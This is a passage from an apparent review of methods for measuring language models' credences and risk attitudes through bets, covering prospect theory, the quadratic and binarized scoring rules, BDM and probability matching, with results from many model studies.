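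The contrast with Pal and colleagues' results could have several causes. Barkan and colleagues asked about the models' own abilities instead of world events, showed no market price, required only a yes or no, and fitted the utility function afterwards. A model that can see the estimate it has just written might also compare it with 50%.

### Large and small stakes in a made-up currency

In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) let models choose their own stakes. Six models answered 100 mathematics and logic questions. Three others, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking, then predicted which answers would be right. They saw each question and a short description of each answering model, but not its name. In half the runs, they also started with a million units of a fictional currency, LLMCoin, and bet between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction at even odds.

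Larger bets were more often correct:

| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Todasco sees the stakes as a signal of confidence that plain yes-or-no predictions lack. However, he never asked the models for a probability, so the pilot can't show whether the stakes matched one. The models could also have based their stakes on a cue, such as a description of the answering model as strong, that would predict both a correct answer and a large bet.

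Some of the link between large stakes and accuracy may also exist because both increased over the four rounds. The 150 bets in each round could not together exceed the bankroll, so a first-round bet could average at most about 6,700 coins. By the last round the average bankroll had grown to 4.3 million, enough for about 29,000 coins per bet. The models learned after each round which answers had been right, and their accuracy rose from 75% to 87%. These increases can't fully explain the accuracy of the largest bets, which were right far more often than the average bet even in the last round. But the smallest bets were about as accurate as the first round as a whole, and one Qwen run contributed 150 of them by staking a single coin on every prediction in its first round. Comparing stakes within rounds would give a cleaner result.

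Accuracy was 81.5% with coin bets and 79.1% without them, but with only nine runs in each condition, the difference could be due to chance.

### Decisions under stated costs

The experiments so far leave it unclear whether a bad choice comes from a bad probability or from a failure to act on a good one. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate these explanations by using problems with a known right answer. They give a model a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and ask how likely the outcome is in a new case. In separate prompts, they ask it to label the new case positive or negative under nine pairs of penalties for the two kinds of error. Each pair sets a threshold, between 0.1 and 0.9, for the probability above which "positive" is the better label.

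They call the extra expected cost of a decision, compared with the best one, its regret, and divide it into two parts:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{belief}} + R_{\text{opt}}$$

The belief loss, R_belief, is the extra expected loss from acting on the model's reported probability instead of the true one. The optimization residual, R_opt, is the expected loss of the model's own decision minus that of acting on its report. Suppose the true probability is 0.6 and the model reports 0.8. A false positive has a loss of 7 and a false negative a loss of 3, so the threshold for a positive label is 0.7. The expected loss is 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 for a positive label and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for a negative one. Because 0.8 is above the threshold, acting on the report means choosing the positive label, which makes the belief loss 1. If the model chooses that label, the residual is 0. If it chooses the negative label,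 the residual is −1 and the total regret is 0, so its decision is optimal but inconsistent with the probability it reported.

Sun and colleagues also used the control of supplying the probability. They gave GPT-5.5 its own reported probability without the data and asked it to choose. The table shows how often its decisions fitted that probability, with and without reasoning before the answer:

| What the model had when deciding | Without reasoning | With medium reasoning |
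|---|---|---|
| The data, in a separate context | 87.0% | 98.4% |
| The data and its earlier probability | 89.9% | 99.8% |
| Only the probability | 87.7% | 100% |

A model that reported accurate probabilities but ignored the costs and always chose the likelier label would make decisions that fit its probabilities about 78% of the time, because the true probabilities and thresholds are spread evenly. GPT-5.5 without reasoning does not do much better than this baseline, and supplying the probability barely helps, which suggests that it has difficulty weighing the costs. With reasoning, it makes no errors when the supplied probability is its only information about the label. Its few mismatches in separate contexts therefore probably occur because it uses a different probability when it decides.

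This is a much closer match than Pal and colleagues found, but the task is also easier to pass without a standing belief, because both prompts include the data and a model can calculate nearly the same frequency twice. Agreement on events that the prompts give no data about would be stronger evidence that the model already had a credence before reading them.

The nine thresholds also make it possible to check whether a model's decisions are consistent. As the threshold rises, a consistent model should switch from the positive to the negative label only once. GPT-5.5 with reasoning did so in every case. Qwen 3.6 without reasoning did so in 71% of cases with no features and 45% of cases with five. No single probability would explain its choices in the remaining cases.

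Models can be much less responsive to penalties when declining to answer is an option. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points barely changed how often models answered.

Sun and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to see whether better probabilities would lead to better decisions. In one task, the model judged the chance of serious hail from weather descriptions and decided whether to issue a warning. On a scale where the worst possible regret is 1, rewarding the model only for accurate probabilities cut its belief loss by 0.125. Its total regret fell by just 0.024 when it made the decision in a separate context, but by 0.111 when its stated probability was still in the conversation. Rewarding the model only for good decisions cut its total regret by 0.184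 in separate contexts, but its belief loss by only 0.020.

On the hail task, the stated probability strongly influenced the small model's decisions only when it was in the model's context. On a similar task with clinical notes, training on probabilities reduced belief loss by 0.079 but improved decisions by less than half that amount, even with the stated probability in context.

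## Separating belief from attitudes to risk

Sun and colleagues could separate errors of belief from errors of choice because they set the odds and the costs themselves. An experimenter who offers a model a bet on an election usually knows neither the model's credence nor how much it values the payoffs, and its choice depends on the product of the two.

### One equation with two unknowns

Suppose an agent is indifferent between a sure 50 dollars and a ticket that pays 100 dollars if an event E occurs and nothing otherwise. If the utility of getting nothing is 0, then

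$$p \cdot u(100) = u(50)$$

This is one equation with two unknowns, the credence p and the shape of the utility function u. If the agent's utility is the square root of the money it receives, 50 dollars is worth 7.07 to it and 100 dollars is worth 10. It is therefore indifferent when 10p = 7.07, or p = 0.707. An observer who assumes linear utility will instead solve 100p = 50 and conclude that the agent's credence is 0.5, even though the agent thinks E is more than twice as likely to happen as not.

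Many other combinations of credence and utility would produce the same choice:

| Utility of x dollars | Attitude to risk | Credence in E |
|---|---|---|
| x^0.25 | Strongly risk-averse | 0.84 |
| x^0.5 | Risk-averse | 0.71 |
| x | Risk-neutral | 0.50 |
| x^2 | Risk-seeking | 0.25 |

All four agents are also indifferent between a sure 500 dollars and a ticket that pays 1,000 if E occurs, so raising the stakes in proportion doesn't distinguish them.

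### Probability weighting and state-dependent utility

Knowing the utility function isn't enough if the agent also distorts probabilities. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people actually choose between gambles. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which is often what they already have. A gain or loss x has the value

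$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\sigma} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\sigma} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

An exponent σ below 1 means that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. The number λ measures loss aversion, and at λ = 2 a loss hurts twice as much as an equal gain pleases. People then multiply each value by a decision weight instead of the probability itself:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

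When γ is below 1, small chances get too much weight and large ones too little. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) gives the median values Tversky and Kahneman found in people in 1992: 0.88 for the exponent, 2.25 for loss aversion and 0.61 for γ in gains.

At γ = 0.61, an agent with a credence of 0.70 gives the event a weight of only 0.53. Even if its utility is linear, it will pay no more than 53 dollars for the 100-dollar ticket, and an observer who ignores the weighting will infer a credence of 0.53. For an event that the agent considers 5% likely, the weight is 0.13, so the observer will infer a credence more than twice the agent's actual one.

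Loss aversion can be just as misleading. A coin-toss bet that pays 100 dollars for a win and loses 50 otherwise gains 25 dollars on average. At the median human parameter values, the gain is worth 57.5 and the loss −70.4, and both get about the same weight, so the typical person refuses the bet. An observer who assumed linear utility would conclude that the person believed the chance of winning was less than 1/3.

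The value of money may also depend on whether the event happens. Suppose a farmer has a credence of 1/3 in a drought, which would ruin his harvest and make each dollar worth twice as much to him. A ticket that pays 100 dollars in a drought has an expected utility of 1/3 × 200 = 66.7. A sure 50 dollars is worth 1/3 × 100 + 2/3 × 50, which is also 66.7. He is indifferent between them, so the observer infers a credence of 0.5. A ticket that pays 100 dollars if there is no drought is worth 66.7 to him as well, so his bets on the drought match those of someone who thinks it as likely as not. Savage's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that a prize has the same value whatever happens.

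A language model could have the opposite bias. If training has made it reluctant to profit from disasters, winnings may be worth less to it when they come from an earthquake, and its bets on earthquakes would then understate its credence.

### Gambles with known odds

When the odds are stated, a model's choices mostly reflect its attitude to risk and its arithmetic. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o stated its certainty equivalent for each of a series of gambles, meaning the guaranteed amount it considered as good as the gamble. A risk-neutral agent would name $90 for a 90% chance of $100. GPT-4o was approximately risk-neutral, but prompts that gave it a different personality made it risk-averse or risk-seeking, and openness to experience had the largest effect. A risk attitude measured under one prompt may therefore not apply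 under another.

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, offered nine models choices between a sure amount and an even chance of two outcomes, with gains and losses of £0.20 to £12. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. GPT-4o mini took more than half of the gambles with a lower expected value than the sure amount. Estimates of loss aversion ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with 2.25 in the classic study of people and 1.96 in a recent meta-analysis. When most of these models refuse a bet, loss aversion is therefore less likely to be the reason than it would be for a person.

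When the two options had equal expected value, most of the models preferred the sure one. This preference can make a model look risk-averse in a fitted curve even if it favors the sure option only to break ties. All the gambles were at even odds, so the experiment also can't show how the models weight small or large probabilities.

Asking models how much they value the outcomes doesn't solve the problem. Marks and Vollberg asked nine models how good or bad each outcome would feel. When the models rated outcomes one at a time, eight gave gains more intense ratings than equal losses, but this difference largely disappeared in their choices. In the two models studied most closely, the ratings did not reliably explain choices better than the amounts of money did.

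### Reasoning and conversational models

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on three basic pairs of gambles. They varied the order of the options, whether outcomes were gains or losses, and whether the prompt asked for an explanation. Some prompts stated the odds, while others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble.

The models fell into two groups, reasoning models and conversational models. Among the best-known models, the reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximises expected payoff, while the conversational models' choices correlated at below 0.5. Conversational models often changed their choices when the options were reordered or when gains became losses. Comparisons between pairs of open models with and without training in mathematical reasoning suggest that this training is a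 key reason for the difference.

In the table, an exponent of 1 is risk-neutral, and "determinism" measures how reliably the chooser takes the option that the fitted curve ranks higher, up to a maximum of 1,000:

| Chooser | Exponent, stated odds | Exponent, past payoffs | Determinism in gains, stated odds | Determinism in gains, past payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (reasoning) | 0.87 | 1.01 | 1,000 | 460 |
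| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.86 | 0.99 | 832 | 1,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 0.81 | 0.98 | 815 | 147 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (conversational) | 0.89 | 1.07 | 221 | 4.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (conversational) | 0.93 | 1.57 | 27 | 2.61 |
| GPT-4.1 (conversational) | 0.79 | 1.53 | 205 | 0.01 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.98 | 96 | 7 |

With stated odds, the reasoning and conversational models have similar exponents, and the main difference is that the conversational models are less consistent. With past payoffs, the reasoning models stay close to risk-neutral, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash appear to become risk-seeking.

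Some of that change could be in belief, because a model has to work out the odds from the list. In one of Ge and colleagues' examples, a 70% chance appears as 15 wins in 20 draws, which a careful reader would estimate as 75%. The exponents are also uncertain. When Ge and colleagues fitted another version of prospect theory to the human choices with stated odds, the exponent fell from 0.87 to 0.04, although both versions fitted about equally well. They warn against treating the parameters as precise estimates.

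### Odds in words

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, gave seven models 35 pairs of lotteries, 256 times each. They switched off reasoning in the open models and told GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to calculate expected values. The estimates of loss aversion ranged from 0.01 to 4, far more widely than in Marks and Vollberg's study. The ban on calculation is a likely reason, since a model that works out expected values treats gains and losses alike. Most of the models were also smaller, which could be another reason. For two of the seven models, prospect theory fit the choices too poorly for the parameters to mean much.

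Wang and colleagues then replaced the numbers with words such as "likely" and "doubtful". To measure the probability a model attached to a word, they had it choose between a prize at a numerical chance and the same prize at a chance described by the word. If the model chose each option half the time when the number was 68%, they took the word to mean 68%. Because the prize was the same in both options, its utility cancelled out, as in some elicitation methods from experimental economics. But a model that avoids vague odds would be indifferent at a lower number, so this method would underestimate the probability it attached to the word.

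When words replaced the matching numbers, the exponents changed little in most models, but loss aversion and probability weighting shifted substantially. The larger models were more stable but still varied. Bets on real events usually come with evidence in words, so risk attitudes measured with numerical odds may give the wrong correction for these bets.

### Does the attitude stay the same across tasks?

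Even with numerical odds, the format of the question can affect the result. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes a test that offers eleven sure amounts against a gamble and varies the answer format, the order of the options and how the prompt presents the sure amounts. None of these changes should affect a real preference. Certainty equivalents varied less in the larger models.

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, found much larger effects from changing the story. He gave five models, including GPT-4o and o3, three options with the same expected value. In a sports scenario, the options were half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two points. When the game was tied, the models took the safe option 89% of the time. When the team was behind and the same numbers described points the opponent would not score, they took the riskiest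 option 86% of the time. In a story about changing careers, however, they became more cautious when facing a loss. The difference between gains and losses disappeared when Payne gave two of the models the choices as bare mathematics.

These results are evidence against the idea that a model has the same attitude to risk in every scenario, but weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. Because the options had equal expected values, a risk-neutral model would have no reason to prefer any of them, and small differences in wording can decide its choice. The sports scenario may also have changed which outcomes were worth pursuing. The losing team was 15 points behind with two minutes left, and a coach who wants to win has good reason to gamble when far behind and to protect a narrow lead.

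*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for stable attitudes. The researchers tested six models and 100 people on flying a drone through hidden winds, assigning urgency levels to patients and investing in a simulated market. In each task the model rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which they placed on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive. They fitted a curve relating the rating to the decision and used the area under it to measure risk attitude.

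Five of the six models ranked in the same order from most cautious to most aggressive in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the rank correlation between the drone task and each of the others was only 0.33. How strongly decisions responded to the danger rating was also less stable across tasks.

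Sun, Min and colleagues intended their method to separate how a model perceives risk from how it responds to it, but the method treats a model's danger rating as its belief. Suppose two models both think a crash is 30% likely and fly equally cautiously. If one rates the danger at 30 and the other at 50, the second will seem bolder because it is no more cautious despite its higher rating. A model that exaggerates danger in its ratings in every task would keep the same place in the order even if all the models had the same attitude to risk.

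The tasks also make the results harder to interpret. Models rated the danger of a drone flight after finishing it, so the outcome could have affected the rating. In the medical task, a patient's risk score and level of urgency are nearly the same judgement on two scales. Because the danger rating isn't a probability, it may already include how bad an accident would be. The study therefore shows a fairly stable relationship between two outputs, but this could come from a stable attitude to risk, a stable way of using the rating scale, or both. Stating the probability of a crash in the prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

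Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, used Gemma 2 9B's choices between gambles with stated odds to find a pattern in its internal activity that corresponded to its risk preference. Adding the pattern made the model choose risky options more often, but it also changed the model's ratings of how risky real activities such as bungee jumping were. Risk preference and perceived risk may therefore not be separate in the model. However, the effect on ratings peaked at an earlier stage of processing than the effect on choices, and the ratings may reflect how harmful an activity is as well as how likely it is to go wrong.

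### Recovering preferences from beliefs and decisions

An experimenter who treats the stated probability as the belief can solve for the preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this for four medical problems with Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. They asked for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate context, for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then looked for the penalties for a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral that best explained the decisions.

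For example, let a false alarm cost 1, a missed case 3 and a deferral 0.4. At a probability p, the expected costs are 1 − p for diagnosing the condition, 3p for ruling it out and 0.4 for deferring. The best choice is to rule the condition out below 13%, to diagnose it above 60% and to defer in between. Someone who observes where the model switches can work backwards to the ratio between the costs. Yamin and colleagues allowed for some randomness by making each action less likely as its expected cost L rises:

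$$P(a) = \frac{e^{-L(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-L(a')}}$$

The fitted costs matched 61% to 82% of the models' decisions, while the costs the models reported when asked in general terms matched only 24% to 58%. Part of this gap is expected because Yamin and colleagues fitted the costs to the same decisions, but the gap is still another reason not to rely on a model's own account of its values.

Sun and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The fitted costs usually moved toward the user's, but often stopped short or went past them. For GPT-5, they moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of cases with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. The instructions influenced most decisions, but the models' original preferences often kept some influence too, so Sun and colleagues somewhat overstate the result when they say that models tend to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting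 the user's. An experimenter who tells a model to maximise logarithmic utility, as Pal and colleagues did, should therefore check that it does so. Newer models may follow such instructions more closely, as GPT-5.5 with reasoning did in Sun and colleagues' tests.

The estimated preferences can be wrong if the stated probabilities differ from those the model uses to decide. In the example, suppose that when the model reports 20%, it decides as if the probability were 13%. It will then seem to switch from ruling out to deferring at 20%, and the fitted cost of a missed case will be 2 instead of 3. Yamin and colleagues tried adding random errors to the probabilities and averaging five reports for each patient, and the fitted costs hardly changed. But neither check would detect a model that always overstates the probability.

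The reported probabilities also changed when the prompt mentioned costs. They typically differed from the original reports by 0.22 for Llama and 0.16 for DeepSeek, about twice as much as when the researchers simply asked again. This changed the fitted costs little for DeepSeek but more for Llama.

### Correcting bets on unknown events

A practical remedy is to measure the model's attitude to risk on known chances first and then use the result to interpret its bets on unknown events. The experimenter offers tickets that pay 100 dollars with stated chances and finds the certainty equivalent of each through a series of choices. An agent with square-root utility would give these answers:

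| Stated chance of 100 dollars | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 dollar |
| 30% | 9 dollars |
| 50% | 25 dollars |
| 70% | 49 dollars |
| 90% | 81 dollars |

The experimenter then offers a ticket on E. If the agent values it at 50 dollars, its credence in E is slightly above 0.70 according to the table, which agrees with the exact answer of 0.707. This method doesn't require a formula for utility, and it corrects for probability weighting. The agent with linear utility and a γ of 0.61 would value a ticket at 53 dollars whether the ticket had a stated 70% chance of winning or depended on an event in which the agent had a credence of 0.70.

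The size of the correction depends heavily on the measurement conditions. Leaving probability weighting aside, Ge and colleagues' exponent of 0.87 for GPT-5.1 would raise an inferred credence of 0.50 only to 0.55. Wang and colleagues told GPT-5 Mini not to calculate expected values and found an exponent of 0.447, which would raise the same credence to 0.73. The experimenter should therefore use the same answer format and reasoning settings for the known chances as for the bets.

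The remedy assumes that the attitude carries over from known chances to unknown ones. People often prefer known odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Yamin and colleagues found that models, too, chose differently when the prompt stated a probability. The models deferred less often, as if deferring had become more costly. If supplying the true probability had changed only the models' beliefs, the original fitted costs should have predicted how much their decisions would improve. But the correlation between predicted and actual improvements was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when the predictions used costs refitted to the decisions made with the stated probability.

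The experimenter can partly test the assumption by offering one ticket on E and another on E not happening. The two corrected credences should add up to 1. Suppose the agent with square-root utility and a credence of 0.707 dislikes unknown odds so much that it treats the chances of winning as 0.6 on the first ticket and 0.2 on the second. It then values the tickets at $36 and $4. The corrected credences are 0.6 and 0.2, and the experimenter can tell from their sum of 0.8 that the attitude did not carry over.

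The farmer, however, would pass this test, since he values each of his tickets at 50 dollars and would seem risk-neutral on stated chances. His credence of 1/3 in a drought would still look like 0.5. Tests are therefore safer when they use events unlikely to change the value of the winnings, such as whether a trivia answer is correct.

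## Choosing an elicitation method from experimental economics

Measuring a model's attitude to risk and then correcting its bets takes many extra queries, and the correction fails if the attitude changes between tasks. Economists have tried to avoid the correction by designing payments under which the agent does best by reporting honestly.

### The quadratic rule

Under the quadratic rule, an agent reports a probability r for an event E and receives 1 − (o − r)² dollars, where o is 1 if E occurs and 0 if it doesn't. This is a dollar minus the Brier score of the report. For an agent with credence p, the expected payment is

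$$\begin{aligned} &p\,[1-(1-r)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-r^2] \\ &= 1 - p + 2pr - r^2 \\ &= 1 - p(1-p) - (r-p)^2 \end{aligned}$$

Only the last term depends on the report. It is zero when r equals p and reduces the average payment for every other report, so the rule is proper. With a credence of 0.8, an honest report earns an average of 84 cents and a report of 0.7 earns 83.

The proof assumes that the agent values every dollar equally. If its utility is the square root of the money it receives, an agent with a credence of 0.8 will choose the r that maximises

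$$0.8\sqrt{1-(1-r)^2} + 0.2\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{0.8\,(1-r)}{\sqrt{1-(1-r)^2}} = \frac{0.2\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

and the solution is about 0.74. Compared with an honest report, this one gives up 3 cents if E occurs and gains 9 cents if it doesn't, which appeals to an agent that dislikes low payments. An experimenter who knew the utility function could work backwards and would find that a report of 0.80 from this agent means a credence of 0.87. But then the experimenter would have to measure the agent's attitude to risk after all.

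### Paying in chances of winning

The binarized scoring rule keeps the quadratic formula but pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. The agent makes a report, the formula turns the report and the outcome into a percentage, and a random draw with that chance of success decides whether the agent wins. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, used a prize of $8. The table shows the chances of winning for several reports, with the overall chance for an agent whose credence is 0.8:

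| Report | Chance if E occurs | Chance if it doesn't | Overall chance at credence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

If W is the overall chance of winning, the agent's expected utility is

$$W\,u(8) + (1-W)\,u(0) = u(0) + W\,[u(8)-u(0)]$$

With only two possible payments, the shape of the utility function between them no longer matters. Any agent that prefers $8 to nothing should maximize W, and the proof for the quadratic rule shows that an honest report does this.

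The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, or BDM, also pays in chances of winning. The agent reports r, and the experimenter then draws a number t at random between 0 and 1. If t is below r, the agent wins the prize if E occurs. Otherwise it wins the prize with a chance of t. Suppose an agent with a credence of 0.8 reports 0.7 and the draw is 0.75. It gets a 75% chance of winning when the bet on E would have given it 80%. If it reports 0.9 and the draw is 0.85, it has to take the bet on E and misses an 85% chance. Over all possible draws, its chance of winning is

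$$rp + \int_r^1 t\,dt = \frac{1+p^2}{2} - \frac{(r-p)^2}{2}$$

which is highest at r = p. The incentive is weak, though. At a credence of 0.8, a report of 0.7 lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point under the binarized rule and by only half a point under BDM.

### Matching a bet to a known chance

The method of matching probabilities doesn't require the agent to report a number. The experimenter offers a prize if E occurs or the same prize with a known chance q, and looks for the q at which the agent is indifferent. At that point

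$$p\,u(\text{prize}) + (1-p)\,u(0) = q\,u(\text{prize}) + (1-q)\,u(0)$$

Subtracting one side from the other leaves (p − q)[u(prize) − u(0)] = 0, so p = q. Probability weighting also cancels if the agent distorts both chances in the same way. Wang, Lin and colleagues used this method to measure the probabilities that models attached to words such as "likely".

Economists often look for the point of indifference with a price list. Suppose a model has answered a trivia question, and E is the event that its answer is right. In each row of the list, the model chooses between 100 points if the answer is right and 100 points with the chance shown:

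| Known chance | Agent with credence 0.73 | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | Bets on the answer | Bets on the answer |
| 60% | Bets on the answer | Takes the known chance |
| 70% | Bets on the answer | Bets on the answer |
| 80% | Takes the known chance | Takes the known chance |
| 90% | Takes the known chance | Takes the known chance |

The first agent switches once, between 70% and 80%, so its credence is in that range. A second list from 71% to 79% would narrow the range to 73–74%, or to exactly 73% if the agent is indifferent in the 73% row. The second agent switches three times, so no single credence explains its choices. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (Chan, Charness and colleagues, 2025) used a switching point to measure people's confidence in their own estimates. Participants estimated the share of white squares in a grid, then chose between a bet that paid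 $3 if their estimate was within three percentage points of the truth and a bet that paid $3 with a known probability.

An experimenter can save queries by halving the range after each choice. If the model bets on its answer when the alternative is a 50% chance of the same prize, the next offer is 75%, and seven choices narrow the credence to less than one percentage point. But after one wrong choice, the search can't return to the half of the range that contains the credence. If the model sometimes gives different answers to the same prompt, running every row several times and finding the chance at which it picks each option half the time is safer. The experimenter should also swap the order of the options, since a model that favours whichever comes first will otherwise seem too confident or too cautious.

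Many betting tests only require knowing whether a credence is above a cutoff, not its exact value. A bet that gains 2 if it rains and loses 1 otherwise is worth taking when the credence in rain is above 1/3. To test for this, the experimenter can offer a choice between a prize if it rains and a 1/3 chance of the same prize. Someone who picks the prize for rain should also accept the bet, unless risk aversion interferes. Danz and colleagues recommend coarse questions of this kind when a theory predicts a change in behaviour at a particular cutoff.

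### When the event changes the value of the prize

The binarized rule, BDM and matching probabilities all still assume that winning is worth the same whether or not E occurs. Let winning add v₁ to the agent's utility if E occurs and v₀ if it doesn't. Under each of these methods, the agent's best answer is then

$$r = \frac{p\,v_1}{p\,v_1 + (1-p)\,v_0}$$

This equals p only if v₁ and v₀ are the same. For the farmer with a credence of 1/3 in a drought that would double the value of his money, it is 0.5, the same wrong figure his bets gave. If a model puts the chance of an earthquake at 20%, and a prize would be worth half as much to it after an earthquake, it would report 11%.

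Choices between prizes can't expose the error. Tsakas (2021) shows in *Identification of misreported beliefs* that any credence between 0 and 1 fits an agent's choices equally well if the values of the prizes change to compensate. For example, an agent that has a credence of 0.8 in E and values the prize equally whether or not E occurs makes the same choices as an agent that has a credence of 0.5 and values the prize four times as much if E occurs.

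Tsakas proposes a follow-up question that reveals the direction of the error, but not its size. The experimenter must be able to do something that makes E more likely, such as donating to a candidate's campaign when E is that candidate's victory. After reporting a probability under the binarized rule, the participant chooses between two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings both the prize and the donation, and tails brings neither. In the second, heads brings only the prize, and tails only the donation. Someone who values the prize more if the candidate wins will prefer to get the prize and the donation together. Choosing the first toss therefore means the reported probability was too high, and choosing the second means it was too low. A language model could answer the same question, but it would have to believe that the donation might happen and that it would help.

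With trivia questions, the prize's value is less likely to depend on the event, although a model trained to value being right might prefer to win when its answer is correct.

### Explaining the incentives can make reports worse

Danz and colleagues tested the binarized rule on a task where they knew the honest answer. They told students the chance that the experimenter had selected a red urn instead of a blue one, for instance 20%, and asked for the chance that the urn was red, so participants only had to repeat the number. In the instructions, they told everyone that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning. One group of 60 also saw the chances of winning for each possible report, while another group of 60 did not.

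Among those who saw the numbers, 41.5% of reports differed from the stated chance, compared with 21.7% among those who didn't. When the stated chance was something other than 50%, the figures were 52.8% and 20.3%. Most of the additional errors were toward 50%. The table of payments may explain this. At a credence of 0.8, moving the report to 0.7 lowers the chance of winning the prize by 5 percentage points if E occurs and raises it by 15 if E doesn't. One participant noticed that reporting 50% guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was, and mostly reported close to 50%. Participants' measured risk attitudes did not predict these errors, so ordinary risk aversion is probably not the cause.

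A calculator that computed the overall chance of winning lowered the error rate for chances other than 50% to 39.8%, still almost twice the rate without the numbers. Some participants may have failed to combine the two chances, but others seem to have wanted insurance against the less likely outcome. In a separate test, Danz and colleagues removed the question about beliefs and asked 162 people to choose a pair of winning chances. With a 20% chance of red, half chose a pair closer to the middle than the best pair.

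Errors like these can change a study's conclusions, as Danz and colleagues found when they repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition. Without the numbers, men put their chance of winning a tournament about 15 percentage points higher than women with similar performance did. With them, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

Other elicitation methods share this problem. Danz and colleagues found that giving participants details of the payments also increased errors under the quadratic rule, from 25.6% to 39.2% for chances other than 50%. *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) found that revealing BDM's incentives led to more false reports because participants misunderstood the incentives. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviews such tests and concludes that the incentives in the most popular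 methods discourage honest reports. Chan and colleagues avoided the binarized rule for this reason.

A verbal description does less harm. An equivalent version of the binarized rule uses two random numbers between 0 and 1. The participant wins if E occurs and the report is above the smaller number, or if E doesn't occur and the report is below the larger one. When Danz and colleagues described this procedure without listing the chances of winning, 24.5% of reports were false, close to the rate with no description.

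Language models may not hedge as people do, and a model that can do the algebra should work out that honest reporting is the best strategy. An experimenter can check by running the urn task with and without the table of payments. If a model reports 0.8 when the prompt gives only the stated chance but 0.7 when it also contains the table, the table is distorting its reports. Any mismatch between those reports and the model's bets would then be weak evidence about its credences.

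### Paying for a belief and a choice together

Paying an agent for both a forecast and a bet gives it another reason to misreport. For an agent with square-root utility and a credence of 0.7 in rain, the best report under the quadratic rule alone is 0.65. If the agent will also receive a dollar from a bet when it rains, its best report falls to 0.58, because a low report pays more on dry days, when the bet pays nothing. Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, cite evidence that people hedge in some games when they receive money for both a choice and a reported belief.

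The usual remedy is to pay for either the choice or the reported belief, selected at random. But this isn't enough when the belief is about the agent's own choice, as Pęski and Stewart show with a multiple-choice test. An agent that is unsure of the right answer may be certain that one option is wrong. It can choose that option and then collect a high payment for reporting that its answer is almost certainly incorrect.

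Suppose a right answer pays $1, the quadratic rule pays up to $2 for the reported chance that the answer is right, and a coin toss decides which payment counts. An agent whose best guess has a 40% chance of being right earns an average of 96 cents if it gives that guess and reports 40%, but $1 if it gives an obviously wrong answer and reports 0%. BDM avoids this incentive to answer wrongly when the prize depends on the answer being right, because an honest reporter's chance of winning is (1 + p²)/2, which rises with p, the chance that the answer is right.

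Hedging is easier to prevent with language models than with people, because an experimenter can ask for the forecast and offer the bet in separate contexts. A model that doesn't know about the bet can't use its forecast to hedge. To measure confidence in an answer, the experimenter can have the model answer without mentioning a second payment, then put the answer into a new prompt that offers the choice between bets.

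### ChatGPT under BDM

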